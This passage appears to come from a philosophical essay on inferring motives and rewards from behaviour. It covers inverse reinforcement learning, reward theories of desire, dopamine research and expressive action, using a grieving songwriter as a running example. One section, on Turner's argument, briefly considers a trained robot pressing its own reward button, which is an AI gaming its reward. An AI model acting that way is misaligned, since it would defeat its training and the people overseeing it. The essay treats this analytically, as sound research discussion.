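Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, raised a different objection, that people often choose for reasons that a ranking of results leaves out. In "Rational Fools" (1977) he distinguished sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes you ill and you act to stop it, you act from sympathy, and you will feel better if you succeed. If knowing about it doesn't make you feel worse, but you act to stop it because you think it is wrong, you act from commitment. The songwriter might finish the song because leaving it unfinished would make her miserable, or because she promised her brother. The same utility function could fit her choices in both cases. It therefore shouldn't be read as a measure of how well things go for her, since someone who acts from commitment may knowingly choose what is worse for herself.

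Sen's best-known example of a choice that depends on the menu comes from "Internal Consistency of Choice" (1993). A dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or take nothing, and politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one of them. Assuming that she isn't indifferent, her choice from the smaller basket requires

u(nothing) > u(apple)

and her choice from the larger one requires

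u(apple) > u(nothing)

No utility function can rank taking nothing both above and below taking an apple. The solution is again to describe the outcomes in more detail, by distinguishing "taking the last apple" from "taking an apple and leaving another". The guest can then rank taking nothing above the first and below the second.

The repair is reasonable because most people recognise the rule of manners behind it, but we did not find that rule in her choices. Her choices would have been just as inconsistent if she took apples only from baskets holding an even number of them, and a modeller could have relabelled those outcomes too. Sen himself allowed in "Maximization and the Act of Choice" (1997) that someone like the guest may maximise while caring about the menu or about how a result comes about, like a person at a garden party who would enjoy the most comfortable chair but won't race anyone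 for it. Optimisation can therefore cover manners, promises and much else, but the modeller has to get the description of the outcomes from somewhere other than the choices.

### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm starts with a policy, or a record of what someone did, and looks for a reward that would account for it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the problem formally in 2000, knew that a policy is usually compatible with many rewards. A reward of zero for everything, for instance, always fits because it makes every policy equally good. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes the early remedy, which was to look for the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

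People make mistakes, so later algorithms usually assume that people are more likely to choose better actions but don't always do so. In one common model, called Boltzmann-rational, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. Suppose the songwriter spends three mornings out of four on the song and the fourth on advertisements. In the simplest version of the model, odds of 3 to 1 mean that the values differ by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. This calculation depends on the assumption that her choices vary randomly. If she works on advertisements exactly when the rent is due, the algorithm has treated a rule as noise. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that human departures from rationality are often systematic in this way, and that systematic mistakes mislead algorithms that expect random ones.

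They therefore asked what an algorithm could infer if it didn't assume how rational the person is. It would have to work out two things at once, the reward and the planner, by which they mean whatever turns a reward into a policy. A planner and a reward are compatible with someone's behaviour if the planner, given that reward, produces the behaviour. Here are three compatible pairs for the songwriter:

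| Planner | Reward for a morning on the song | Reward for a morning on advertisements | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Works on the song |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Works on the song |
| Habit: picks the song whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Works on the song |

If the rational pair is right, she wants to write the song. If the anti-rational pair is right, she loathes writing it and always does what she likes least. If she has only the habit, she wants neither to write it nor to avoid it. The same construction works for any planner. Let p be a planner, however far-sighted, and p(R) the policy it produces from a reward R. Define an opposite planner −p that treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), since the two changes of sign cancel. Every pair of planner and reward therefore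 has an opposite pair that predicts the same behaviour.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Running the planner on the reward in any compatible pair produces the songwriter's policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The habit pair is close to this minimum because it adds little to the policy except a reward of zero. A rational planner with a reward of 1 for following the policy and 0 for departing from it is also close, as is the same pair with both signs reversed. Reversing both signs in a more sensible pair also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity can't distinguish a plausible account of what she wants from its exact reverse.

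These results hold for any programming language in which the few operations involved are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pairs are much more complex than the degenerate ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would favour the degenerate pairs. Their evidence is that judgments of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer what someone wants from their behaviour.

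Someone who wanted to help the songwriter would need to know which pair was right, because they might lend her a studio if they thought she wanted the song but try to get her away from it if they thought she loathed it. In practice, anyone would quickly reject the anti-rational reading, and Armstrong and Mindermann ask how people so often agree about what others want. They conclude that people share what they call normative assumptions, such as a rough idea of what counts as sensible behaviour, which they can't have learned from observing behaviour alone.

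### When the planner is known

Suppose the songwriter is approximately rational and we know exactly how her rewards produce her behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows how much uncertainty about the reward remains. If she follows the Boltzmann-rational model, her policy determines her reward function up to two kinds of change, neither of which affects how the reward ranks policies in her present environment.

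One kind is potential shaping. Assign a number Φ to each situation, and replace the reward r for each step with

r′ = r + γΦ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

where γ is the discount. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 for having a draft and 0 for having a blank page or a finished song. If the original reward is 10 for finishing and 0 for everything else, the two rewards are:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
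|---|---|---|
| Blank page to draft | 0 | 9 |
| Leaving the draft alone for a morning | 0 | −1 |
| Throwing the draft away | 0 | −10 |
| Draft to finished song | 10 | 0 |

A writer with the original reward wants to finish a song. A writer with the shaped reward likes starting one, is uncomfortable while the draft is unfinished, and gets nothing from finishing except an end to the discomfort. If either starts today and finishes tomorrow, her discounted total is 9. If either starts a draft and never finishes it, her total is 0. The first writer never receives the reward for finishing, and the second writer's reward of 9 for starting is offset by discomfort of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9. Both writers rank every policy the same way, so they would behave alike, although it would be natural to describe their motives differently.

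The other kind of change moves reward between the possible results of an action and leaves its average the same. Suppose a radio station plays half the songs people send it. One songwriter gets a reward of 10 if the station plays her song and 0 if it doesn't. Another gets 5 for sending a song in, whether or not it is played. Both have an expected reward of 5, so both will send a song if the postage costs them 2. But if the station starts to play only one song in ten, the expected reward for the songwriter who wants airplay falls to 1 and she stops, while the other still expects 5 and keeps sending songs.

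An observer who had watched them only in the old conditions could not have predicted this. Skalse and Abate prove that no algorithm of this kind can guarantee a reward that stays accurate when the environment changes, even slightly. Some rewards that fit the old behaviour are as far apart in the new environment as Skalse and Abate's measure of distance allows, because enormous rewards and penalties can cancel out under the old probabilities but not under slightly different ones. This is a worst-case result, and an observer with some idea of which rewards are plausible could do better. They prove a similar result for an agent that changes how much it discounts future rewards.

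The inference is also sensitive to errors in the assumed planner. If the algorithm uses the Boltzmann-rational model and must recover the correct ranking of policies, the only error it can tolerate is about how noisy the songwriter's choices are. An algorithm that assumes she behaves optimally can tolerate no error at all, and even when the assumption is true, it can usually learn only which policies are best, not how she would rank the others. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people discount the future differently from most of these models, and that they often care about risk. Nobody has a complete model of how a grieving songwriter's preferences lead her to spend mornings at a desk, so an algorithm cannot recover her reward exactly.

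### Measuring whether there is a goal at all

Researchers have recently asked how strongly an agent's behaviour points to any goal, which is a more basic question than which reward the agent has. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine a measure by MacDermott and colleagues. On that measure, a mouse is directed towards cheese to the extent that we can predict its movements by supposing it optimises for getting cheese. The measure is lowest for a mouse that moves at random and highest for one that always takes the single best route. It would exclude the stone, which can't affect where the cheese is or whether it gets any.

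Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such measure is objective. In a maze with no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese behaves no differently from one that is wandering about, so the measure cannot detect a goal that is out of reach. A more recent method by Everitt and colleagues partly addresses this by estimating an agent's abilities and then comparing its behaviour with the best it could do. It is also unclear how finely to describe the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. The songwriter may want this song, any fitting memorial to her brother, or relief from feeling that she owes him one. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits a system.

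This conclusion is too strong if it means that all descriptions are equally good. Swapping the cheddar for brie, or feeding the mouse beforehand, would rule out some of them. But the experimenter has to think of the alternatives first, and there are endless ways to make a goal more specific.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal representations of a language model, GPT-OSS-20B. They asked it to find its way to a marked square in grids with walls. It did worse in larger and more maze-like grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid did not affect its performance. In one test they added a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of its runs, and 75 per cent of its inefficient moves were towards it. It is hard to tell from behaviour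 alone whether the key had become a minor goal in itself or was only a distraction.

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, which are programs that try to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. They also recovered plans for several moves ahead. The model's actions were broadly consistent with the map. This helps to separate goals from beliefs, since a step away from the goal may be sensible if the model's map is mistaken. The findings are weaker evidence about what the model wants, because a system can contain information about where something is without valuing it, and the researchers had told the model what to aim for.

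### Evidence beyond the record of choices

Someone who knew the songwriter would have more evidence than a diary of her mornings. Hypothetical choices distinguish many motives. If she hopes a serious record will make her name, she should lose interest if she can only release the song anonymously, whereas loyalty gives her no reason to. We can learn more by changing what she believes. Suppose she feels guilty because she thinks she ignored her brother's last phone call, and then a friend proves he never rang. If she is relieved and puts the song away, guilt was probably a large part of her motive. This method resembles reward devaluation in rats.

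Arghal and colleagues cite Amin and Singh's result that such experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The observer must be able to design environments, and the agent must observe everything relevant, behave optimally and keep exactly the same goal in each new case. People don't meet these conditions. An observer is also limited in what experiments they can do with a bereaved person, and can't repeat the week of the funeral with one detail changed.

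The obvious way to rule out the idea that she hates what she pursues is to ask her. To use her answer, we have to assume that people usually know something of their own motives and usually report them honestly, because speech is behaviour too, and an anti-rational planner that extended to speech would have her say the opposite of what she wants. The assumption is sensible, though Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that something as trivial as the order of the questions can change what people say about their values.

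Brain data might help if one pattern of activity reliably accompanied wanting and another accompanied dread. Researchers would have to establish this with people whose wants they already knew, presumably from what those people said and did. Brain data therefore depends partly on the same assumptions as choices and testimony. It could still expose a mistake, for instance if the songwriter reported calm loyalty but her brain showed strong signs of fear.

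### If a model predicted every choice

A defender of behaviourism could reply that all these tests concern what she would do. If a model correctly predicted her choices in every possible circumstance, including those where she learns that her brother never rang, there might be nothing left to discover about her motive. Dietrich and List trace this idea to a philosophical form of behaviourism, which holds that having a belief or desire is just being disposed to behave in certain ways.

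The reply is stronger than it may seem, because we can distinguish motives that fit all her actual choices by asking what she would do in other circumstances. The hired writer who ranks the finished songs as she does would stop if the fee were withdrawn, but she would continue. An ordinary habit would not adjust sensibly to a new studio, a new deadline and news about her brother. A "habit" that did adjust to all of these would respond to reasons just as a goal does.

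A correct prediction need not come from a correct account of the motive. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, so further watching would reveal nothing new, yet the rational and anti-rational pairs still make the same predictions. A model trained to imitate her letters might also predict her choices without containing any reward she pursues.

The writers who differ over drafts and finished songs are a harder test for the reply. Potential shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged in every environment with the same situations and discount, so changing the odds or closing off a route would not make the writers choose differently from each other. Abel and Ho would treat the two rewards as different expressions of one goal, much as someone can aim to eat out less or to cook at home more. If a reward is only a notation for preferences,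 they are right, and there is no further fact about which of the two writers someone is. If it is also something that happens in a person, such as a feeling or a signal in the brain, then one writer gets it when she begins the song and the other when she finishes. Their motives would then differ, but none of their choices would reveal it.

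## Is desire itself a kind of reward?

Some philosophers think that reward is something in the brain, not just a notation for preferences, and that to want a thing is for the brain to treat it as rewarding. If they are right, and if every motive is a desire or comes from one, then every motive involves reward, including whatever motivates a grieving songwriter to keep writing.

Fred Dretske suggested in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that an animal's desires determine which results it learns from. Timothy Schroeder developed this into a theory of desire in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and he and Nomy Arpaly defended it in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). They call something rewarding if it triggers a particular kind of learning, which makes the behaviour that led to it more likely in similar circumstances. The theory is about desires for final ends, so the songwriter's desire for new guitar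 strings needs no separate account if she wants them only because she wants to play.

### From the effects of desire to its nature

People could identify water by its look and taste long before they knew its chemical composition. Schroeder thinks we are in a similar position with desire. Someone who wants tea tends to make some, to enjoy the prospect of it and to keep thinking about it, but these may be only the effects of wanting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), which Schroeder wrote, sets out the case roughly as follows:

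1. A desire is whatever in the brain is the common cause of these effects on action, feeling and thought.
2. That common cause is the reward system, a set of brain structures that release the chemical dopamine.
3. The output of the reward system is a form of unconscious learning. Pleasure is one of its effects.
4. So to desire something is for the thought or perception of it to drive this kind of learning.

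This account handles some cases better than the more common view that a desire is a disposition to act. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can't say why he does it. Pober (2024) points out in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* that the man doesn't seem to want the radios on, and that on the reward theory his disposition alone isn't a desire. Wishes about the past raise the opposite difficulty for the disposition view. The songwriter may want her brother to have known how much she admired him, though she can do nothing about it now. On the reward theory she can still have that desire, provided that finding proof in his diary that he knew would set off the learning.

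It also doesn't follow that people want only pleasure. Arpaly and Schroeder describe an inexperienced dancer, Juan, who matches his partner's step and sees his partner smile. If his brain responds with a learning signal, the smile is something he wanted, probably as a sign of approval. He may also enjoy it, but the enjoyment results from getting what he wanted. Similarly, someone can want to do her duty for its own sake. Pober notes that the theory implies only that she will feel a little better when she sees signs that she is doing it.

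Even if all four steps are sound, they do not show that every motive is a desire. Habits also move people to act, and some philosophers think that judging something to be good can do so without any prior desire. Others think emotions can too, and Nietzsche attributed much of what people do to drives. Schroeder has the strongest case that all desires involve reward, but he needs a further argument to show that all motives do.

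### Learning from surprise

In the standard account of this kind of learning, the brain compares what it gets with what it expected and learns from the difference, known as the reward prediction error:

error = reward now + reward now expected later − reward expected a moment ago

Suppose a monkey sees a light, presses a lever and gets juice with a reward of 10. At first, it expects no reward. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that later rewards count in full and that each error fully corrects the expectation at the previous step.

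| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the lever press | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Second | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Third | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth, with no juice | 10 | 0 | −10 |

On the first trial the juice is a surprise, and the monkey learns to expect a reward of 10 after pressing the lever. On the second, pressing the lever raises its expectation from 0 to 10, so the prediction error occurs then, and the juice is no longer a surprise. By the third trial, the light raises the expectation instead. The error moves no earlier because nothing predicts the light. If the juice then fails to arrive, the monkey gets 10 less than it expected.

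In 1992 Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found a similar pattern in monkeys that could earn apple juice by pressing the left of two levers when a light blinked. Pober writes that the monkeys pressed both levers erratically at first, and their dopamine neurons became more active when the juice arrived. Later they pressed only the left lever, and the neurons responded to the light instead of the juice. The juice was presumably as good as before, so the neurons were not simply registering how good it was.

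Researchers now dispute whether dopamine carries a prediction error. On a rival account, ANCCR, an animal that gets a reward looks back for what caused it, and dopamine conveys what *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* calls a causal association signal. The two accounts differ about timing. If prediction errors move back from the reward to the cue, the dip in dopamine when a reward fails to arrive should develop with the response to the cue or before it. But *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that responses to the cue emerged after about 25 trials without the reward, and dips only after about 107. A prediction-error model could fit this result if animals learned when to expect a reward only after learning that one was coming.

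Another difficulty is that dopamine sometimes rises gradually as a reward approaches. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports that this depends on the time between trials, which prediction error does not obviously explain. However, Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weaken an animal's response to a cue more when they come unannounced than when another cue announces them, and argued that this favours forward-looking prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the animals may have treated the two cues as alike. If so, every announced reward would have helped to preserve the original association.

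The reward theory could survive if ANCCR is right, since some events would still have to count as rewards to start the backward search. The identification of desire with dopamine looks less secure. A critical review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that dopamine neurons also respond to novelty and uncertainty, and that 14 per cent of midbrain dopamine neurons respond to unpleasant events such as pain, at least when the animal might be able to control them. The reviewer suggests that dopamine indicates an opportunity or a challenge more than the satisfaction of a desire.

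Even a perfect record of prediction errors would not distinguish the writer who is rewarded for finishing songs from the one who is rewarded for starting them. Suppose each has learned what to expect, then leaves her draft alone for a morning instead of finishing it. The writer who is rewarded for finishing gets no reward that morning, and the reward of 10 that she expected is now a day further off and worth 9, so her error is −1. The writer who is rewarded for starting expects no reward from finishing, but she gets −1 for the discomfort of an unfinished draft, so her error is also −1. The errors match at every step because potential shaping changes the rewards and the expectations by amounts that offset each other. To tell the writers apart, a neuroscientist would have to measure the reward separately from the error.

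### Wanting without liking

Another philosopher, Carolyn Morillo, drew a different conclusion from the same neuroscience. She argued that the release of dopamine is pleasure, and that because this release also causes action, desires are episodes of pleasure. The best-known evidence against her view comes from the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, who in 1998 tested whether rats need dopamine to enjoy sugar.

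They injected a toxin that destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the parts of the rats' brains thought to matter for reward. The rats stopped eating and drinking, and the researchers had to feed them through a tube. To measure enjoyment without requiring the rats to fetch anything, they put sweet or bitter liquids into the rats' mouths and recorded their faces. Rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, much as human babies do. The dopamine-depleted rats reacted normally, which suggests that they still liked sugar although they no longer wanted it enough to eat. In a later experiment, Cindy Wyvell and Berridge increased dopamine with amphetamine. A cue for sugar then made rats work harder to get it, but their faces showed no extra enjoyment when they tasted it.

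Facial reactions are only indirect evidence of what a rat feels, but they support Schroeder's claim that dopamine is not itself pleasure, and they make it easier to understand how the songwriter could badly want to write without liking it. However, Berridge thinks dopamine's main job is to make cues attractive, and so motivating, rather than to teach. The rats in the 1998 study could still learn to dislike a sweet taste that the researchers had paired with nausea. If Berridge is right, the third step of Schroeder's argument is in doubt.

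Some philosophers still try to explain desire by pleasure, despite the evidence. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies analyses wanting something as a disposition to feel pleasure in it when one imagines it. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Peter Carruthers argues that pleasure represents value and drives both decisions and learning. She need not enjoy the work on either view, but on Smithies' view she must be disposed to feel some pleasure in the song when she imagines it, even if imagining it also hurts.

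### Does an agent want what trains it?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes the assumption, common in discussions of artificial agents, that a system trained with rewards will want reward. One of Turner's examples is someone who goes for pizza with friends. The taste causes a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as that the shop is nearby and that it will be fun to see everyone. None of these thoughts was about reward, so there is no reason to expect the person to come to want reward above all. Turner makes the same argument about a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. The training strengthens the robot's tendencies to notice rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular motive to press it.

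Training favours whichever agents collect the most reward. Turner argues that it therefore favours agents that aim at anything that reliably accompanies reward as much as agents that aim at reward itself. If an agent gets a reward for reaching a goal, and the goal is always the only red object in sight, seeking red objects works as well as seeking reward. Evolution likewise favoured creatures that left many descendants without making that their main concern. These arguments show that reward need not become an agent's aim, though they do not show that it never will. Turner thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. He also hadn't analysed systems that are trained on text before this training begins, which might already have learned what a reward is.

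Turner's argument is less damaging to Schroeder than it first appears, because the reward theory implies that people want whatever triggers the learning signal, not the signal itself. The red object is a better counterexample, because the agent pursues red things even though it was never rewarded for their redness. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the state that an agent acts to bring about from the measure of success that shapes its learning, and points out that people, unlike many artificial systems, keep learning while they act. A person who pursued red objects that brought no reward would probably lose interest. So the two kinds of goal tend to converge in people, though they may differ at any given moment.

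### What a desire is for

Pober gives two examples of this gap. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child and buys one years later. His mouth waters as he unwraps it, but it is far too sweet and he gets no reward. Marge is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, tries them to be polite and loves them. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, what someone wants depends on what is rewarding when she gets it, so Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer did not want the Milky Way. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that Marge wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do, while Homer wanted a taste that he wrongly believed the bar would give him.

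Pober thinks it is simpler to say that Homer wanted the Milky Way and was disappointed. He therefore identifies a desire with the brain's expectation of reward rather than the reward it receives. He also argues that the reward comes too late to explain the action, since people must be moved to get something before they have it. Arpaly and Schroeder had considered and rejected this option because an expectation can be false, whereas a desire can only go unsatisfied. Pober replies that nothing prevents desires from representing the world, and on Arpaly and Schroeder's own theory desires involve representations.

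Pober's version seems better suited to explaining motives. If the songwriter expects the finished song to bring her brother closer, but feels nothing when she plays it back, it would be odd to conclude that she had never wanted to finish it. But his version depends more heavily on there being a system that predicts reward, so ANCCR would be a bigger problem for it if correct.

On either version, it may be hard to tell what the desire is for. The blinking light set off the monkeys' dopamine, but presumably they didn't want the light for its own sake. The rewards people write for artificial agents also often combine final ends with means to them, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy find in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. To tell the two apart, Schroeder asks whether something would remain rewarding if its link with other things were broken. The light would lose its effect if juice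 stopped following it. If the song stayed rewarding after the songwriter learned that nobody would ever hear it, then fame was not the only thing she wanted from it.

When Schroeder applies his theory to hunger, he reaches the surprising conclusion that a child reaching for a bread roll wants it only as a means to keeping things like blood sugar at the right level. The Notre Dame reviewer objects that this confuses the biological function of hunger with what the child wants. The reviewer also thinks Schroeder conflates two meanings of "reward", one for whatever reinforces behaviour and the other for being given something one desires. If these are kept separate, a theory of reinforcement is not automatically a theory of desire. Schroeder can reply that the identity is a discovery about the brain and doesn't have to follow from the meanings of the words, but then his case depends on how good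 the evidence is.

### Desires that teach nothing

Some desires seem to have no connection with learning. A composer who asks her executor to burn her sketches after her death can't learn from the result, because she will never find out whether he did it. Schroeder answers that having a desire requires only that the brain be organised in a certain way. If she saw the sketches burning, the sight would contribute to a learning signal, just as a switched-off light bulb would light up if someone pressed the switch.

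An artificial agent whose training is over might still steer around obstacles towards a goal and try another route when one is blocked, even though nothing that happens to it will change how it behaves in future. The reward theory implies that this agent has no desires. It also implies that a creature could want sunny days without feeling better when the sun came out or being disposed to do anything about the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that this can be "hard to swallow", and describes a looser alternative on which a creature has a desire if it has enough of the usual signs of one.

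The theory is more convincing as an account of desire in people and other mammals than as an account of what desire must be in any agent. Perhaps every human desire involves reward. But this would be a fact about how mammals are built, and we could not infer from it that anything with a motive must be a reward learner.

### What more an agent might need

Even if the modest theory is true, and the songwriter's brain treats the finished song as more rewarding than anything else she could do, we can still ask whether she is acting for reasons or only doing what her brain has learned to do. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that reinforcement learning produces systems with goals because, unlike supervised learning, which trains a system on correct answers, it is sensitive to what their outputs bring about. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial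 agency*, adds that a system which uses a model of its environment to search ahead can act for reasons in a reasonable sense. A writer who goes for a walk because walks have worked before needs no such model, but one who goes because she foresees that a walk will help her hear the rhythm of the second verse is closer to what Butlin describes.

*Two Kinds of Purposive Action* sets a higher standard, requiring that someone who acts for a reason be aware of having one and know that she could explain herself if she had to. A system can search ahead without meeting this standard. Harry Frankfurt, Michael Bratman, David Velleman and Christine Korsgaard each require more than a strong desire and a good forecast, though they disagree about what else is needed.

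Frankfurt argued in 1971 that a person can want to have a desire, and can want a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. He called the latter a second-order volition. An unwilling addict wants the drug but wants to be moved by his desire to stay clean, so when he takes the drug he acts on a desire he does not identify with. The songwriter may want to be moved by love for her brother rather than envy of a rival. A reward model can include this if its description of each step records her motive, because she can then get more reward for writing a line out of love than for writing the same line out of envy. The model doesn't explain why her second-order desire should count as what she herself wants. It might be just one more desire, and appealing to a still higher one would raise the same problem. Frankfurt later said that identifying with a desire means being satisfied with it,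 in the sense of having no inclination to change it. A model could represent that too if it included her motives among the things she could change.

The reward theory can already distinguish an addict's behaviour from what the addict intrinsically desires. Addiction makes the brain predict more reward from a drug than the drug delivers, and Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that addictive behaviour doesn't come from intrinsic desires. If desires are expectations, as Pober thinks, this distinction is lost, because the inflated prediction is itself a desire. Neither version separates willing from unwilling addicts, as Frankfurt does, since a willing addict could have the same faulty predictions and be content with them.

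Bratman thinks an account of motives also needs planning. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) he argued that an intention is neither a desire nor a belief. Once the songwriter has decided to finish by the anniversary of her brother's death, she stops weighing up whether to, works out what she must do first, and rules out a tour that would conflict with it. In later work he added policies about how much weight to give particular desires, such as a policy of ignoring what reviewers might think. Reinforcement learning can accommodate much of this. An agent can commit itself to a course of action until some condition is met, and it may collect more reward that way because reconsidering takes time. But Bratman thinks it is also irrational to have plans that can't all succeed, or to intend an end while refusing the necessary means. A reward model can show that incoherent plans usually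 reduce her reward, but it would need an extra rule to count them as mistakes when they don't.

Velleman's account is the easiest to express as a reward. He thinks that agents have a standing aim of understanding what they are doing, which leads them to favour actions that make sense to them. This aim adds to their other motives. Suppose the advertising work is worth 6 to the songwriter and the song 5, but only the song makes sense to her as something she would do. An extra reward of 2 for intelligible actions raises the song to 7, so she chooses it. Velleman assumes that she has other motives besides this aim. Without them, maximising intelligibility might lead her to a very dull life. He also thinks that having this aim is part of what makes someone an agent. The model can include the aim without explaining why being an agent should depend on it.

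Korsgaard's view fits least well. In *Self-Constitution* (2009) she argues that an action must come from the agent as a whole and not from some force at work in her, and that a person makes herself into a unified agent by choosing according to principles she can endorse. A desire is at most a proposal, so even if the songwriter's grief is stronger than every other motive, she still has to decide whether to treat it as a reason. Giving her a reward for keeping to her principles, large enough that she would never break them, would turn those principles into another force competing with her desires, which is the picture Korsgaard rejects. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* similarly argues that an honest person shows integrity in how she pursues her goals, rather than pursuing it as one goal among several.

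A defender of reward could answer that the brain must have learned this way of pursuing goals, probably because other people approved of it. That may well be true, and it would explain how the songwriter came to ask whether her grief is a good reason to write. But she would still have to answer the question, and she couldn't do that just by learning that her brain finds the song rewarding.

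## Do expressive actions aim at anything?

The night after her brother's funeral, the songwriter took out his old guitar and shouted one line over the same two chords until her voice gave out. She wasn't trying to write anything, nobody could hear her, and she didn't expect to feel better. Months later, the line is in the song, and she spends her mornings calmly deciding whether to keep it.

An expressive action is one that someone does out of an emotion, to give it form or vent it, with no evident further purpose. The shouting is a clear case, and the song may be one too. If such actions aim at nothing, it is hard to see what the person doing them could be maximising.

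### The belief-desire account and its exceptions

The usual philosophical account of action comes from Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). On this account, someone acts for a reason when she has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, believes her action is of that kind, and acts because of this attitude and belief. A woman who wants to light the room and believes pressing a switch will do it has a reason to press the switch. Many later philosophers define the belief more narrowly, as a belief that the action is a means to something the agent wants.

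Rosalind Hursthouse argued in "Arational Actions" (1991) that some actions don't fit. Her examples include ruffling someone's hair out of love, kicking a door in anger, jumping for joy, covering one's face in the dark out of shame, throwing an "uncooperative" tin opener out of the window, and rolling around in one's dead wife's clothes out of grief. Most actions of these types, she thought, meet three conditions:

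1. The agent acts intentionally.
2. She does not act for a reason, in the sense of having a desire and a belief that together show what good she saw in the action.
3. She would not have done it if she had not been in the grip of an emotion.

Hursthouse called such actions arational because they aren't done for a reason, though they aren't contrary to reason either. She accepted that a woman who gouges holes in a photograph of someone she hates wants to do so, but held that the woman lacks a suitable belief. The woman need not believe that the gouging will express her hatred or give her pleasure, and it would be absurd to suppose she believes the photograph is the person. Hursthouse allowed exceptions, such as a parent who ruffles a child's hair in order to show love, and she thought the usual account worked perfectly well for someone running away from a bull.

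The songwriter's shouting meets all three conditions, but most of her work on the song does not. When she opens a rhyming dictionary, she wants a rhyme and believes she will find one there, and she could do this on a morning when she isn't in the grip of grief. But she wants the rhyme for the verse and the verse for the song, and when her friend asks what the song is for, she has little to add. Hursthouse's challenge therefore applies to the song as a whole, even if it doesn't apply to the steps in writing it.

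Nicholas Bloom (2010) replies in *Explaining Emotional Outbursts* that no action meets all of Hursthouse's conditions. Once someone has identified her emotion, she can want to express it and choose an action she believes will do so. Until then, Bloom argues, whatever the emotion makes her do is more like a reflex, and so unintentional. The songwriter is a counterexample. She may work for months without knowing whether she feels grief, guilt or anger, which the philosopher R. G. Collingwood thought was typical of artists. But she chooses her words too carefully for her writing to be a reflex.

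### Supplying the missing belief

Michael Smith replied in "The Possibility of Philosophy of Action" (1998) that Hursthouse had overlooked the simplest pair of desire and belief. The widower wants to roll around in his wife's clothes, and he believes he can do so just by doing what he is doing. The songwriter wanted to shout the line and believed she was shouting it. Smith admitted that this was "distinctly unsatisfying", since we still want to know why anyone would want to do these things. He added that grief disposes people to cry, to dwell on memories and to hold on to reminders. On his view, the belief and desire make the widower's behaviour an action rather than something that happens to him, and his grief explains why he has the desire.

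Adam Kovach and Craig De Lancey objected that if grief already disposes people to act in these ways, the belief and desire are superfluous. Smith's desire does resemble the reward function that assigns +1 to whatever the songwriter does, because we can supply it only after we know what she did. But beliefs influence what people do out of emotion more than this objection allows. Neither the widower nor the songwriter believed that the action would achieve anything. Still, he would presumably stop if he learned that the clothes belonged to a neighbour, and she would probably have put the guitar down if she had noticed that it was not her brother's.

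Peter Goldie also defended the belief-desire account, in "Explaining Expressions of Emotion" (2000), but he thought that some of Smith's desires needed more explanation. He called a desire primitively intelligible if nothing explains it except the emotion it is part of. Wanting to scratch out the eyes of someone you hate is primitively intelligible, but wanting to scratch a photograph of them is not. Goldie thought that the woman who scratches her rival's photograph wants to attack her rival, holds back because she is civilised, and imagines the attack instead, with the photograph standing in for the rival. He conceded that this explanation doesn't work for kicking a table, which needn't stand for anyone, and that Hursthouse was probably right about such cases.

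The song addresses the brother as "you", which may support Goldie's explanation. Perhaps the songwriter wants to talk to him and, since she can't, imagines doing so. His death stops her, rather than good manners, but Scarantino and Nielsen (2015), in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, point out that people turn to symbols for many reasons, including someone's absence or death. Kovach and De Lancey raised a more serious difficulty, which is that people can imagine something without doing anything about it. The songwriter could just lie in bed and imagine talking to her brother.

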